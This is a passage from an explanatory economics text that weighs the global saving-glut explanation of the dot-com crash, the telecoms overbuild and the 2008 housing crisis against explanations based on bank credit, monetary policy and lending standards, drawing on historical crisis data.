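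Suppose total savings are $100 billion and grow by 3 percent a year. Entrepreneurs own $40 billion and earn 8 percent. The other savers own $60 billion and earn only 1 percent, because supervision costs them 7 percentage points. A bubble that grows with the economy and has a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year returns about 2 percent on average, so these savers move all $60 billion into it. Government debt must match that return, so the interest rate rises from 1 to 2 percent.

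When the bubble collapses, savers have to put the $60 billion elsewhere, and the interest rate falls back to 1 percent. Savers are now desperate for assets, though nobody is saving more than before. The government can sell them bonds without pushing the interest rate up, until its debt has replaced the whole bubble. Since the interest rate is below the growth rate, the government can then keep running modest deficits forever.

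The American figures fit this sequence fairly well. The budget went from a surplus at the end of the 1990s to a deficit of 4.8 percent of national output in 2004, yet short-term real interest rates fell almost to zero. Public debt grew by about $500 billion between the end of 2000 and the end of 2003, and foreign holdings of Treasury bills rose by nearly as much. Over the first half of the 2000s, foreigners' claims on the United States shifted from shares to debt.

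Kraay and Ventura give two explanations for why the bubble burst, and concede the data cannot distinguish them. In the "benevolent" view, investors stopped trusting one another to keep buying, and the government's borrowing repaired some of the damage. In the "cynical" view, investors expected a new administration to borrow heavily and absorb the savings needed to sustain the bubble, so they sold first. US and foreign shareholders bore the losses, and the US government received the proceeds of the new debt.

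Like Caballero's sketch of emerging markets, the model allows a bubble even in an economy whose capital income exceeds its investment, but it requires the bubble to drive productive firms out of the stock market. The opposite happened in the late 1990s, when high share prices accompanied a surge in spending on computers and networks. The model also assumes, rather than explains, the changes of mood that start and end the bubble. If Kraay and Ventura are right, the crash helps to explain the saving glut of the 2000s, but the boom before it did not require any new surplus from Asia.

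### Profits, scarce shares and the Federal Reserve

Some economists attribute the boom to investors' optimism about productivity. Kraay and Ventura object that the stock market tripled in value between 1995 and 2000, and no plausible amount of investment could have tripled the capital that companies owned. They cite an estimate by the economist Robert Hall that the price of existing capital rose by only about a quarter in those years. Hall suggested that companies had also built up intangible capital, such as brands and better ways of organising work, but it is hard to see why that would have vanished in 2000.

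Uncertainty about future profits is one possible answer to the objection, and the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi have applied it to the Nasdaq. Suppose a company will pay a dividend of $1 next year and investors require a return of 8 percent. If they are sure that dividends will grow by 3 percent a year, the company is worth $20. If they think growth is equally likely to be zero or 6 percent, it is worth either $12.50 or $50, an average of $31.25, although expected growth is still 3 percent. If growth turns out to be zero, the price falls by 60 percent, even though nobody made a foolish mistake and no factory or brand disappeared.

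Some prices don't fit this explanation. In March 2000 the electronics company 3Com sold about 5 percent of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld computers, and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders, at about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day of trading at $95, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $140, yet it closed at about $82. Investors who wanted to profit from the gap had to borrow Palm shares and sell them, but very few were available to borrow.

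Many internet companies were in a similar position. They sold a small part of their shares to the public, while founders and early investors usually agreed not to sell for about six months. Enthusiasts could therefore set the price, because doubters had few shares to sell. With so few shares available, a modest amount of money, foreign or American, could raise prices a long way. This scarcity may also help explain why prices fell in 2000, when many of those agreements expired and insiders could sell. But it explains extreme prices in a few hundred young companies much better than the rise in the market as a whole.

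Lower interest rates can help to explain why the Nasdaq recovered in late 1998, but they are a weak explanation of its final rise. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 5.5 to 4.75 percent that autumn, after Russia defaulted and a large American hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management, nearly collapsed. The Nasdaq reached its low in October, between the first cut and the last. Investors may also have concluded that the Fed would rescue them again. But the Fed began raising rates in June 1999, and the Nasdaq nearly doubled over the following nine months.

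### How the telecoms companies overbuilt

The telecoms companies left far more behind than the dot-coms did, and their losses came less from their share prices than from mistakes about traffic, competition and debt.

In the late 1990s, executives at UUNET, the internet business of the telecoms company WorldCom, said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and the US Department of Commerce repeated the figure in 1998. Traffic had grown about that fast for a short period in 1995 and 1996, but Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that growth had since slowed to roughly a doubling each year. Over three years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows nearly 2,000-fold, while traffic that doubles every year grows eightfold. A company that built for the faster rate and got the slower one would have about 250 times the capacity it needed after three years.

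Qwest, Level 3, Williams, Global Crossing and others laid cables along many of the same routes at the same time, each planning to win a large share of the traffic. Digging the trench is the main expense, so it made sense for each company to lay many more strands of glass fibre than it needed at first. Engineers were also learning to send dozens of colours of light down one strand, each with its own stream of data, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground. Meanwhile, most American homes still connected to the internet through slow telephone lines and could not generate the traffic that the long-distance networks could carry.

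Companies paid for all this with bonds and bank loans, often at interest rates of 10 percent or more. Equipment makers also lent to their own customers, and by 2000 Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion in financing. Most borrowers accepted such high rates because they expected to earn much more, not because money was cheap.

Once a cable is working, carrying another call or web page costs almost nothing, so rivals with spare capacity can cut their prices nearly to zero. Suppose a company borrows $8 billion at 12 percent and owes $960 million a year in interest. It sells $600 million of capacity in its first year and expects sales to double each year as traffic doubles. If competition halves the price each year, sales stay at $600 million. The company can then pay its interest only by borrowing more, and it fails when lenders stop.

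Lenders stopped lending to telecoms companies in 2000 and 2001. The Canadian company 360networks went bankrupt in June 2001, Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt, and Williams Communications followed in April. WorldCom, which had hidden its falling profits with accounting fraud that eventually came to about $11 billion, filed in July 2002 for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. That month Michael Powell, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told Congress that the industry owed about $1 trillion and had lost about $2 trillion in market value and some 500,000 jobs.

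### What became of the fibre

By common estimates, companies were using less than 5 percent of the fibre in the ground after the crash. That figure overstates the waste, since spare strands had cost little to add, but the glut still left owners unable to sell capacity at a profit. New owners acquired the networks through bankruptcy courts for a fraction of what they had cost to build. Singapore Technologies Telemedia, for example, paid $250 million for a 61.5 percent stake in Global Crossing.

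The new owners had much less debt, so they could charge low prices and survive. Traffic kept growing quickly, and companies gradually put more of the idle strands to use. Around 2005 Google began buying unlit fibre for its own network, and cheap long-distance capacity helped online video spread once homes had faster connections. The forecasters had been right that people would want enormous amounts of capacity, but the original investors had borrowed on terms that did not let them wait for that demand.

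## The housing boom and the 2008 financial crisis

American house prices kept rising while technology shares collapsed. An index of prices in twenty large cities more than doubled between 2000 and its peak in mid-2006, and Americans' outstanding mortgages grew from $6.4 trillion at the end of 2002 to $11.1 trillion by 2007. The excess saving view looks stronger here than for the two earlier crashes, because foreign governments were by then buying American bonds in very large amounts while long-term interest rates stayed low. But the bonds they bought were not the ones that collapsed, and much of the argument about 2008 depends on that fact.

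### From foreign reserves to American mortgages

When China's central bank buys dollars from exporters, it can spend them on US Treasury bonds or on the bonds of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored "agencies" that guarantee mortgages meeting set standards. Its purchases raise the price of these bonds and so lower their yields. The investors who sold them buy mortgage bonds, which are similar but pay a little more, and those yields fall too. Lenders can then offer cheaper mortgages, buyers can afford larger loans, and house prices rise. Higher prices let existing owners borrow more against their homes.

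McCauley (2018), in *The 2008 crisis*, puts foreign official inflows into US Treasury and agency bonds at $1.7 trillion in 2000–07, or about 10 percent of American GDP. Foreign governments owned a tenth of publicly available Treasury notes and bonds in 1985 and more than half in 2008, according to Wolcott (2020) in *Impact of Foreign Official Purchases of US Treasuries on the Yield Curve*.

Between June 2004 and June 2005 the Federal Reserve raised its short-term rate from 1 to 3 percent, which would normally push long-term rates up. Instead the ten-year Treasury yield fell from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, and the rate on a 30-year fixed mortgage fell from 6.4 to 5.7 percent. Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, called the behaviour of long-term rates a "conundrum".

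Foreign buying of American bonds is one possible explanation of the puzzle. Controlling for the usual influences on bond yields, Warnock and Warnock (2005), in *International Capital Flows and U.S. Interest Rates*, estimated that the ten-year yield would have been 1.5 percentage points higher if foreigners had bought no American bonds over the previous year. The 2006 version of the paper put the effect of purchases by governments alone at 0.9 points, and the final version, from 2009, put it at 0.8 for 2005. Federal Reserve economists, whose estimate Justiniano, Primiceri and Tambalotti (2013) cite in *The Effects of the Saving and Banking Glut on the U.S. Economy*, found an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 points for purchases by the surplus countries in 2003–07. All these figures may be too high because some of the purchases were a result of low American rates, which drive money into Asia, where central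 banks absorb it by buying dollars.

A fall of 0.8 of a percentage point in interest rates lets home buyers borrow more, but it can't by itself explain a doubling of house prices. A household paying $1,264 a month can borrow $200,000 for 30 years at 6.5 percent. At 5.7 percent, the same payment supports a loan of about $218,000, 9 percent more. For prices to double, buyers must also have expected them to keep rising, or lenders must have relaxed their terms.

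Foreign governments' share of foreign-held Treasuries has dropped sharply over the past decade, while the share of private investors, especially those operating through financial centres, has risen (Chari and Milesi-Ferretti, 2026).

### A shortage of safe bonds

Bernanke and three Federal Reserve colleagues extended his original account in 2011. Foreign savers, they argued, did not just want American assets but safe ones, and they wanted more of them than the government and the agencies supplied. Their estimates show who absorbed the growth in two kinds of bond between the end of 2003 and the end of 2007, in billions of dollars:

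| | Growth in stock | Surplus countries | Europe | Other foreigners | American residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury and agency bonds | 1,588 | 914 | 170 | 636 | −132 |
| Top-rated private bonds backed by mortgages and other loans | 1,715 | 33 | 401 | 192 | 1,089 |

(The surplus countries are those of Asia, apart from Japan, and the Middle East. The figures include changes in the value of bonds.)

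The surplus countries bought almost none of the private bonds. Foreigners as a group bought more than the entire increase in Treasury and agency bonds, and American investors, left with slightly fewer of these, bought more than a trillion dollars of private substitutes. Setser (2019), in *Capital Flows into the United States Ahead of the Great North Atlantic Financial Crisis*, describes two ways the United States could finance its households' heavy borrowing. It could sell housing risk directly to foreigners, or it could sell them safe bonds while American financial firms kept the housing risk. It largely did the second.

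Wall Street made substitutes for safe bonds by pooling risky loans and dividing the payments into layers. Suppose a bank collects $100 million of mortgages from subprime borrowers, who have poor credit records. It sells $80 million of senior bonds, whose owners are paid first, and $20 million of junior bonds, whose owners bear the first losses. If a third of the loans default and the lender recovers half of each, the pool loses about $17 million and the senior owners lose nothing. If half default, the pool loses $25 million and the senior owners lose $5 million. The senior bonds are safe only if defaults stay below a certain level, and a nationwide fall in house prices raises both the number of defaults and the loss on each. Rating agencies gave their top grade to about 85 percent of private bonds of this kind, compared with 3 percent of the bonds of non-financial companies.

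A weakness of the safe-asset explanation is that the surplus countries bought less than a quarter of the additional apparently safe American securities of 2003–07. Foreigners as a whole bought more than half, but much of that money came from Europe, which had little or no surplus saving. Bernanke and his colleagues themselves concluded that domestic failures, such as poor lending standards and weak supervision, were the main causes of the boom and bust.

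### The banking glut

European banks also financed American housing, but by a different route. In a 2011 column for VoxEU, Hyun Song Shin described how they borrowed dollars in wholesale markets and lent them back to Americans by buying bonds backed by American loans. Much of the money came from American money market funds, where households and firms keep spare cash. It went to Europe and back while Europe's current account stayed close to balance.

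European banks also underwrote subprime mortgage bonds, meaning they assembled the loans and sold the bonds. McCauley counts six of them among the fifteen largest underwriters. The American arm of the Royal Bank of Scotland ranked first with 12 percent of the market, ahead of Lehman Brothers. The other five were Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank, UBS, Barclays and HSBC, and the six together had 35 to 40 percent.

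Some of this business never appeared in the balance of payments. When the New York subsidiary of a Swiss bank borrows in New York to buy mortgage bonds there, no money crosses a border, though Swiss shareholders bear the risk. McCauley estimates that the six banks held $251 billion of private mortgage bonds at the end of 2007, probably most of it through such subsidiaries, and that the Dutch bank ING held another $46 billion. Once he counts these holdings as European, European investors' American bond portfolios contain more bonds backed by mortgages and other loans than Treasury and agency bonds. At the end of 2002, their portfolios had looked much like those of American investors.

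### Which explanation fits the mortgages

Foreign governments' purchases were about twice as large as European purchases of private mortgage bonds and similar securities, but McCauley argues that the European purchases fit better with what happened in the mortgage market. Foreign governments wanted safe bonds with fixed interest rates, so their purchases should have lowered Treasury yields by more than mortgage rates and made fixed-rate loans with agency guarantees more common. European banks relied on short-term debt, so they preferred adjustable-rate loans, whose interest moves with short-term rates. They also wanted the higher yields on mortgages without agency guarantees.

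| | If official purchases dominated | If European banks dominated | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury yields | Lower | No clear prediction | Lower |
| Gap between mortgage and Treasury rates | Wider | Narrower | Narrower |
| Type of loan | More fixed-rate | More adjustable-rate | Fixed-rate share of new mortgage bonds fell from 78% in 2001 to 60% in mid-2007 |
| Agency guarantee | More common | Less common | Bonds without one reached 55% of new issues in 2005 and 2006 |

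The largest change was in the riskiest loans. Between 2002 and 2006, the interest rate on subprime adjustable loans fell by a percentage point relative to the rate on agency-standard loans, even as lenders issued far more of the subprime loans. If borrower demand alone had driven the expansion, the gap should have widened. Lenders also increasingly tied the rates on subprime adjustable loans to Libor, the London rate at which banks borrowed from one another, instead of to Treasury bills. By 2008, almost all such loans in Ohio used Libor.

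The table makes the test look more decisive than it is. When foreign governments buy up Treasuries, other investors have to look elsewhere for yield, which can also narrow the gap between mortgage and Treasury yields. McCauley accepts this, but points out that European investors moved into riskier bonds much further than American ones did. Borrowers may also have shifted to adjustable loans in 2003 and 2004 because the Fed had made short-term rates very low. Low short-term rates can't explain 2006, when they were about as high as the ten-year yield and adjustable loans still made up some 40 percent of new mortgage bonds. By then many borrowers probably needed a low introductory rate to qualify for a loan.

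House prices and household debt rose more in Spain and Ireland than in the United States. Yet reserve managers put only 20 to 25 percent of their money into euros, and Spanish and Irish mortgage rates followed short-term rates, which official bond buying hardly affects. Foreign bank lending, however, was heavy. Foreign banks' claims on Spain rose from 15 percent of its GDP to almost 60 percent, and the net foreign debts of Ireland's domestic banks grew to more than half of its GDP.

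McCauley sees European banks as the common cause of these parallel booms. But Spain's boom fits either a saving or a bank credit explanation, because the two were moving in the same direction within the euro area. Spain's current account deficit reached nearly 10 percent of GDP in 2007, while Germany, whose banks were prominent among Spain's lenders, had a large surplus.

### Financing without saving

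Claudio Borio of the BIS and Piti Disyatat of the Bank of Thailand went further than Shin. In *Global imbalances and the financial crisis* (2011), they argued that the excess saving view confuses saving with financing, which is access to money, including borrowed money. In *Capital flows and the current account* (2015), they argued that spending requires financing, not saving.

When a bank lends someone $300,000 to buy an existing house, it adds that sum to her account. She pays the seller, and the money moves to the seller's account. The buyer now has a debt and the seller has a deposit, but nobody has produced or saved anything. A thousand such loans can raise the price of every house in a town without any saving. Building a new house does require saving, because it uses labour and materials that someone else must refrain from using.

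The distinction also matters across borders. Suppose country A has a trade surplus of $50 billion, country B has a deficit of $50 billion, and country C's trade is balanced. A's exporters deposit their earnings in C's banks, which lend to B's households. C has no surplus or deficit, but its banks bear the losses if B's households default, and could run short of cash if A's exporters withdraw their deposits. Borio and Disyatat compare C to the euro area on the eve of the crisis.

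Borio and Disyatat also doubt that saving determines market interest rates. In *On the centrality of the current account in international economics*, Borio (2015) points out that central banks set short-term rates, and that investors set long-term ones by guessing what central banks will do and deciding how much risk to take. Saving and investment affect these rates only through people's beliefs about the "natural" rate, at which the economy would be at full employment with stable inflation. He also questions how low rates could have been at their natural level if they helped to cause a disastrous crisis. Borio and Disyatat blame the crisis on the "excess elasticity" of the financial system, meaning its failure to restrain credit. They compare weak restraints to a rubber band that stretches easily until it snaps.

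The point about financing seems right, and it means the American deficit can't be used to measure who paid for the mortgages. The point about interest rates is weaker. A central bank cannot keep its rate wherever it likes for long, because a rate that is too high raises unemployment and lowers inflation, and one that is too low raises inflation. If people around the world want to save more, central banks that care about jobs and inflation will end up cutting rates.

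In *Too much saving… or too few financing channels?*, Brender and Pisani (2015) accept that credit was too elastic but argue that the world economy could not have absorbed the extra saving any other way. China, Germany and the oil exporters were earning a rising share of world income and not spending all of it. This weakened demand in other countries, so their central banks kept interest rates low, and households with easy access to mortgages responded most strongly. The current accounts of the United States, Britain, France and Spain worsened by almost $900 billion between 1997 and 2006, three-quarters of the total worsening worldwide, and most of that reflected household borrowing. Brender and Pisani argue that if those households had refused to borrow, the high-saving countries would have grown more slowly and much of their saving would never have existed.

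The American economy gives this reply some support. Even with a historic housing boom, unemployment in 2006 was only a little below its usual level and underlying inflation was moderate, which suggests that the economy would have been weak without the boom. Borio answers that stable inflation is a poor test of whether rates are too low, since a dangerous build-up of debt is also a sign that they are. The disagreement, which data from the boom years can't settle, is over whether a higher interest rate would have given the world a modest slowdown and a smaller crash, or a slump and no crash.

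Brender and Pisani also concede that once American lenders had run out of households that could repay, they went on lending to households that could not. If the world is short of borrowers, someone may have to take on more debt, but that does not require lending to people who will default.

### Whether the Federal Reserve kept rates too low

John Taylor, an economist at Stanford University, blames American monetary policy. In 1993 he proposed a simple rule for setting the central bank's interest rate:

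i = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y,

where i is the interest rate, π is inflation, and y is the percentage by which output exceeds the economy's normal capacity. If inflation is 2.5 percent and output is 1 percent below capacity, the rule gives 2 + 2.5 + 0.25 − 0.5, or 4.25 percent. Taylor argued in 2007 that the rule called for rising rates from 2002 onwards. The Fed instead cut its rate to 1 percent in June 2003 and kept it there for a year. In his simulation, following the rule would have prevented much of the boom in homebuilding.

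The 2 at the start of the formula is Taylor's assumption about the natural real interest rate, which proponents of the excess saving view dispute. If a saving glut had lowered the natural rate to 1 percent, the rule in the example would give 3.25 percent. The glut could therefore justify a policy rate one point lower, but not a rate of 1 percent. Bernanke gave a different defence in January 2010, saying that the Fed has to respond to expected rather than past inflation, and that its policy looked much closer to the rule when the formula used inflation forecasts.

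Low short-term rates, which made adjustable mortgages cheap, are a better explanation for the early years of the boom than for the later ones. The Fed raised its rate from 1 percent to 5.25 percent between June 2004 and June 2006, yet house prices rose throughout that period and fixed mortgage rates ended it only slightly higher.

In the same speech, Bernanke reported that departures from Taylor's rule explained only about 5 percent of the differences in house price growth among twenty industrial countries, while changes in current accounts explained about 31 percent. The 31 percent figure may exaggerate the role of foreign capital, because rising house prices make people feel richer and spend more on imports, which widens the current account deficit. Merrouche and Nier's study of rich countries from 1999 to 2007 also found that capital inflows drove the build-up of financial risks and that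 differences in monetary policy did not.

Taylor's best evidence comes from the euro area, where one central bank sets the rate for every member. He cited research showing that this rate was furthest below the level his rule prescribed in Spain, which had the largest housing boom, and closest to it in Austria, which had none. But Spain also received some of the largest inflows of foreign bank credit, and the low short-term rates and foreign lending each made the other riskier.

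### Lending standards and bank capital

Low rates and plentiful credit don't by themselves explain why banks lent to people with no income. Atif Mian and Amir Sufi found in 2009 that between 2002 and 2005 American mortgage lending grew fastest in neighbourhoods with many subprime borrowers, although incomes there were growing more slowly than elsewhere. Lenders were clearly relaxing their standards, and many could do so with less risk to themselves because they sold the loans to underwriters soon after making them.

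Bank capital rules encouraged the underwriters and their customers by favoring top-rated mortgage bonds over company loans. Banks must fund part of their assets with shareholders' money, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors and other lenders do. A typical rule required $8 of capital for every $100 lent to a company but only $1.60 for every $100 of top-rated mortgage bonds. With $1 billion of capital, a bank could hold $12.5 billion of company loans or $62.5 billion of the bonds. If the bonds paid 0.4 percentage points more than the bank's borrowing cost, it earned $250 million a year, a 25 percent return on its capital. But a 1.6 percent fall in the bonds' value would wipe out that capital. Some banks held their bonds in separate vehicles for which regulators required hardly any capital.

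McCauley objects that lax rules permit risk but do not explain why managers wanted so much of it. He suggests that European banks were seeking market share and size, perhaps as a defence against takeover. He also notes that large banks received better credit ratings because agencies expected governments to rescue them. Similar moral hazard had encouraged lending to South Korean and Thai banks a decade earlier.

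Underwriters also bundled mortgage bonds into further securities, called collateralised debt obligations. They found buyers for the riskier slices, which paid more, but the supposedly safest slices paid so little that the banks mostly kept them. The Swiss banking regulator observed in 2008 that, at least towards the end of the boom, the business worked only because firms such as UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup were willing to hold these slices. If worldwide demand for safe assets had been driving production at that stage, these slices should have been the easiest to sell. Bankers' pursuit of fees and volume seems to explain production in 2006 and 2007 better than savers' demand for safe assets does.

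Weak rules and foreign money probably reinforced each other. Merrouche and Nier found that capital inflows did more to build up financial risk in countries with weaker supervision. A housing boom did not require complex bonds, though. Irish banks hardly used them and Spanish banks used them much less than American banks did, yet both countries had larger booms than the United States, financed by ordinary loans to home buyers and property developers.

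### How much of the boom came from abroad

Justiniano and colleagues tried to estimate how much foreign capital contributed to the housing boom. Their model has patient households, who lend, and impatient households, who make up 61 percent of all households and can borrow up to 85 percent of the value of their homes. Foreigners send the country more goods than they receive, in return for a promise of goods later. The size of this flow is set to match the American trade deficit, which grew from about 1.5 percent of GDP in 1998 to 6 percent in 2006. Patient households will consume the extra goods now, instead of saving, only if the interest rate falls. The lower rate raises demand for houses, which pushes up their prices and lets impatient households borrow more against their homes.

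The saving glut on its own raises house prices in the model by 13 percent. Justiniano and colleagues represent the banking glut by assuming that, from 2003, competition from European banks cut the gap between what borrowers pay and what savers earn by 0.75 percentage points. This raises house prices by 4 percent. The banking glut has a smaller effect because it brings in no new money from abroad. Domestic savers must cut their own spending to fund the extra lending, which partly offsets the extra spending by borrowers. Together the two gluts raise house prices by 17 percent, between a quarter and a third of the actual rise after inflation. Household debt rises from 44 to 56 percent of GDP in the model, while it actually rose to 75 percent.

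These estimates rest on generous assumptions. The model treats the whole trade deficit as the choice of foreigners, though part of it may have come from Americans spending their housing gains. In the model, interest rates also fall by about 1.5 points, almost double the Warnocks' final estimate of the effect of official purchases. Scaled down in proportion, the effect of the saving glut on house prices would be closer to 7 percent than 13.

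The model also leaves out risk, so it makes no difference whether foreigners buy Treasury bonds or subprime ones. Jack Favilukis and colleagues built a model that includes risk and found that foreign purchases of safe bonds had almost no effect on house prices. When foreigners buy the safe bonds, Americans hold more of the risky assets and demand a higher return on them, which cancels the benefit of lower safe rates. This result probably understates the effect of foreign capital, since the extra return on risky mortgages fell during the boom. Foreign capital as a whole may have accounted for between a tenth and a third of the rise in house prices. Whelan (2010), in *Global Imbalances and the Financial Crisis*, also finds only weak evidence that global imbalances caused the crisis.

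### A bank run instead of a dollar crash

Several economists who worried about the American deficit predicted a different crisis, in which foreigners would become unwilling to keep lending to the United States, making the dollar plunge and interest rates jump. Instead, the dollar rose in 2008 and investors rushed to buy Treasury bonds. Foreign governments that had bought these bonds made a profit, while European-owned finance and insurance firms in the United States, excluding banks, lost $110.8 billion that year.

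European banks were in much the same position as South Korean banks in 1997. They owed dollars that they had to repay or renew within weeks or months, and they had put them into assets they could no longer sell. As American money market funds stopped lending to them, they rushed to buy dollars, which pushed up the currency. Like the Bank of Thailand, the European Central Bank could not create dollars, but this time the Federal Reserve lent dollars to foreign central banks, which passed them on to their own banks. By December 2008, more than $550 billion of these loans were outstanding.

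Setser, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, noted that the US current account deficit stayed near 5 percent of GDP during the panic, while private capital flows into and out of the country collapsed from about 15 percent of GDP to almost nothing. Foreign governments were still buying Treasuries, so the country could keep spending more than it earned even after European banks had stopped buying its mortgages. In another piece for the Council, Setser accepts that this was a crisis of confidence in the major American and European financial institutions, but calls any account that leaves out the balance of payments misleading.

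## Whether cheap capital reliably leads to crises

Economists study 1997, 2000 and 2008 because those booms ended in collapse. Three collapses can't show how often abundant capital does no harm, so a fair test also has to include calm years and countries that avoided a crisis.

### Credit growth and external deficits since 1870

The economic historians Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor compiled yearly figures for 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2008. They date a crisis to the year when a country's banks suffer runs, or losses heavy enough to end in bankruptcy, forced mergers or a government rescue. Choosing the year takes some judgement. For example, *Monetary Policy, Inflation, and Crises* (Jiménez and colleagues, 2026) tests its ideas on a chronology that puts the American banking crisis of the Great Depression in 1931, while other lists put it a year or two earlier.

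Alan Taylor (not John Taylor, who proposed the interest-rate rule) used these figures in *External Imbalances and Financial Crises* (2012) to compare how well growth in credit relative to GDP and changes in the current account, each averaged over the previous five years, predict crises. A statistical model gives every country a risk score in every year. The test is how often a randomly chosen crisis year scores higher than a randomly chosen calm year. Guessing would succeed 50 percent of the time.

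| What the model knows | Crisis year scores higher |
|---|---|
| Only which country it is | 64% |
| Country and current account | 69% |
| Country and credit growth | 75% |
| Country, credit growth and current account | 77% |

The current account helps a little in predicting crises on its own, but adds almost nothing once the model includes credit. Taylor's explanation is that a country's own savers and banks can finance a credit boom as easily as foreigners can. Since 1870, when the current account has worsened by 1 percent of GDP, credit has typically grown by only an extra 0.12 percent of GDP. The link has been stronger since 1980, at 0.31 percent, but it is still loose.

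Credit booms also make ordinary recessions worse. The data cover 223 recessions, 50 of which came with a financial crisis. When credit had grown one standard deviation faster than usual beforehand, income per person over the next five years was about 1 percent lower after an ordinary recession and 2 percent lower after one with a financial crisis.

The longer history seems to fit the excess saving view better. Banking crises were common before 1914 and in the 1930s, when capital crossed borders freely or had recently done so. They almost disappeared from rich countries between the 1940s and the early 1970s, when governments restricted capital flows, and returned after governments lifted the restrictions. But Taylor points out that governments also regulated their own banks much more strictly in the decades with few crises, so the history can't show whether capital controls or bank regulation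 prevented them.

### When foreigners finance the boom

Davis, Mack and colleagues (2014), in *Credit Booms, Banking Crises, and the Current Account*, argue that earlier tests used the wrong measure. Jordà, Schularick and Taylor had used the change in the current account. A country that goes from a surplus of 5 percent of GDP to balance has the same change as one that goes from balance to a deficit of 5 percent, but only the second has become a net borrower. Davis and colleagues instead used the level of the current account, in 35 rich and emerging economies between 1970 and 2010, and allowed the effect of credit growth on the risk of a banking crisis to depend on it.

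They found that each extra percentage point of growth in the ratio of private credit to GDP over five years raises the chance of a banking crisis by about 0.1 percentage points when the current account is in balance, and by about 0.5 points when the deficit is 10 percent of GDP. If these effects were constant, 20 extra points of credit growth would add 2 points to the risk in a country with a balanced current account and 10 points in one with that deficit. The average risk of a crisis in any one year was 4.5 percent.

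Their main example compares southern and western Europe with the Nordic countries before 2008:

| | Rise in private credit, 2003–08 (points of GDP) | Rise in house prices, 2003–08 | Current account before the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 145 | 45% | Deficit |
| Spain | 79 | 46% | Deficit |
| Sweden | 74 | 49% | Surplus of 9% of GDP |
| Norway | 39 | 45% | Surplus of 16% of GDP |
| Finland | 38 | 33% | Surplus of 3% of GDP |

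Spain and Sweden had nearly identical booms, but the model's estimated chance of a banking crisis in 2008 was 71 percent for Spain and 6 percent for Sweden, and only Spain had one. This comparison is the best cross-country evidence that foreign capital makes a boom more dangerous.

However, the model was fitted to data that included the 2008 crises, so the 71 percent partly describes what had already happened. Sweden came closer to a crisis than the table suggests, because its banks lost heavily in the Baltic states and the government guaranteed their borrowing. A surplus also does not prove that domestic savers financed a boom. Norway's surplus came from oil revenue that the government invested abroad, while Norwegian banks kept borrowing from foreigners.

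Countries can also have a banking crisis by lending too much abroad. McCauley groups Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland separately because their banks got into trouble in other countries' booms. All four had current account surpluses in 2007. So although a deficit may make a credit boom at home more dangerous, a surplus does not protect banks that have bought foreign mortgages.

### Low interest rates and loose policy

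If cheap capital reliably caused crises, real interest rates should be unusually low before them. Taylor reports that Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas and Maurice Obstfeld studied rich and emerging economies from 1973 to 2010 and found that real rates before banking crises were much the same as in normal times.

The evidence that cheap capital leads to crises is stronger when interest rates are measured against the natural rate. *Loose monetary policy and financial instability* (2023) summarizes research by Jordà, Schularick, Taylor and Maximilian Grimm for SUERF, a European network of central bankers and financial economists. It defines policy as loose when the central bank's real rate is below the natural rate. On average, policy was 3.5 percentage points looser five years before a crisis than at the time of the crisis. The summary adds that credit and asset prices build up when rates stay below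 the natural rate for long periods.

Low interest rates do not necessarily mean loose policy, because a central bank can follow a falling natural rate down without loosening, as with John Taylor's rule, even though capital becomes cheaper. These results therefore support economists who blame central banks more than those who blame excess saving. However, telling low rates from loose policy depends on estimates of the natural rate, which nobody can observe. A saving glut could also still matter if it leads central banks to cut rates too far.

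Jiménez and colleagues found that crises usually follow a period of interest rate cuts and then a period of increases. Credit and asset prices grow during the cuts, and borrowers start to default when rates go back up. In their data on 17 rich countries since 1870, a boom in credit and asset prices raised the risk of a crisis only if rates then rose. The American housing boom fits this pattern well. Capital that stays cheap may therefore be less dangerous than capital that becomes expensive again.

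### The countries that did not boom

Cheap capital was not sufficient to cause a boom in the early 2000s. Long-term interest rates fell around the world, and house prices soared in the United States, Spain, Ireland and the United Kingdom. But German house prices hardly rose, and Japanese land prices fell every year from 1992 to 2006.

A defender of the excess saving view could reply that borrowers in these countries faced different real interest rates. Spain and Germany shared a central bank, which set a rate of 2 percent in 2004, but inflation was about 3 percent in Spain and under 2 percent in Germany. The real rate was therefore negative in Spain and slightly positive in Germany. Japan's rate was zero, but prices there were flat or falling, so its real rate was zero or positive.

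This helps explain Spain and Germany, but the United Kingdom contradicts it. The Bank of England's rate averaged more than 4 percent in 2004 while inflation was below 2 percent, so British borrowers paid higher real short-term rates than Germans or Japanese did. British house prices still rose sharply. The United Kingdom was not unusual. According to Time's report on Bernanke's *Monetary Policy and the Housing Bubble* (2010), 11 of the 20 countries he compared had tighter monetary policy than the United States but larger housing booms.

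Differences in house prices between countries track capital inflows more closely than policy rates, although rising house prices may have caused some of the inflows. *Monetary policy, capital inflows and the housing boom*, by Filipa Sá and Tomasz Wieladek, estimates that in the United States, unexpected changes in capital flows account for 15 percent of the variation in real house prices over five years, changes in monetary policy for 5 percent, and other factors for the remaining 80 percent or so.

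Local history probably explains much of the rest. Germany had overbuilt after reunification in 1990, and its households were cautious about borrowing. Japanese companies and banks were still recovering from the crash of the early 1990s. In both countries people had recent reasons not to expect house prices to rise, so they had less reason to take out large mortgages. Cheap capital seems to lead to a crisis only when combined with something else, such as optimism about prices or lenders who will accept small deposits and weak incomes.

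German savings still ended up in housing booms, because German banks lent to Spain and bought American mortgage bonds. The excess saving view predicts that a country with surplus capital and few uses for it at home will send money abroad, but it is less able to explain why the money went to Spain.

### The 2010s as a test

The US ten-year real interest rate was around 2 percent in the mid-2000s, below zero during 2012, and mostly below 1 percent for the rest of the 2010s. If low returns on capital lead to booms and crashes, the 2010s should have produced larger ones than the 2000s.

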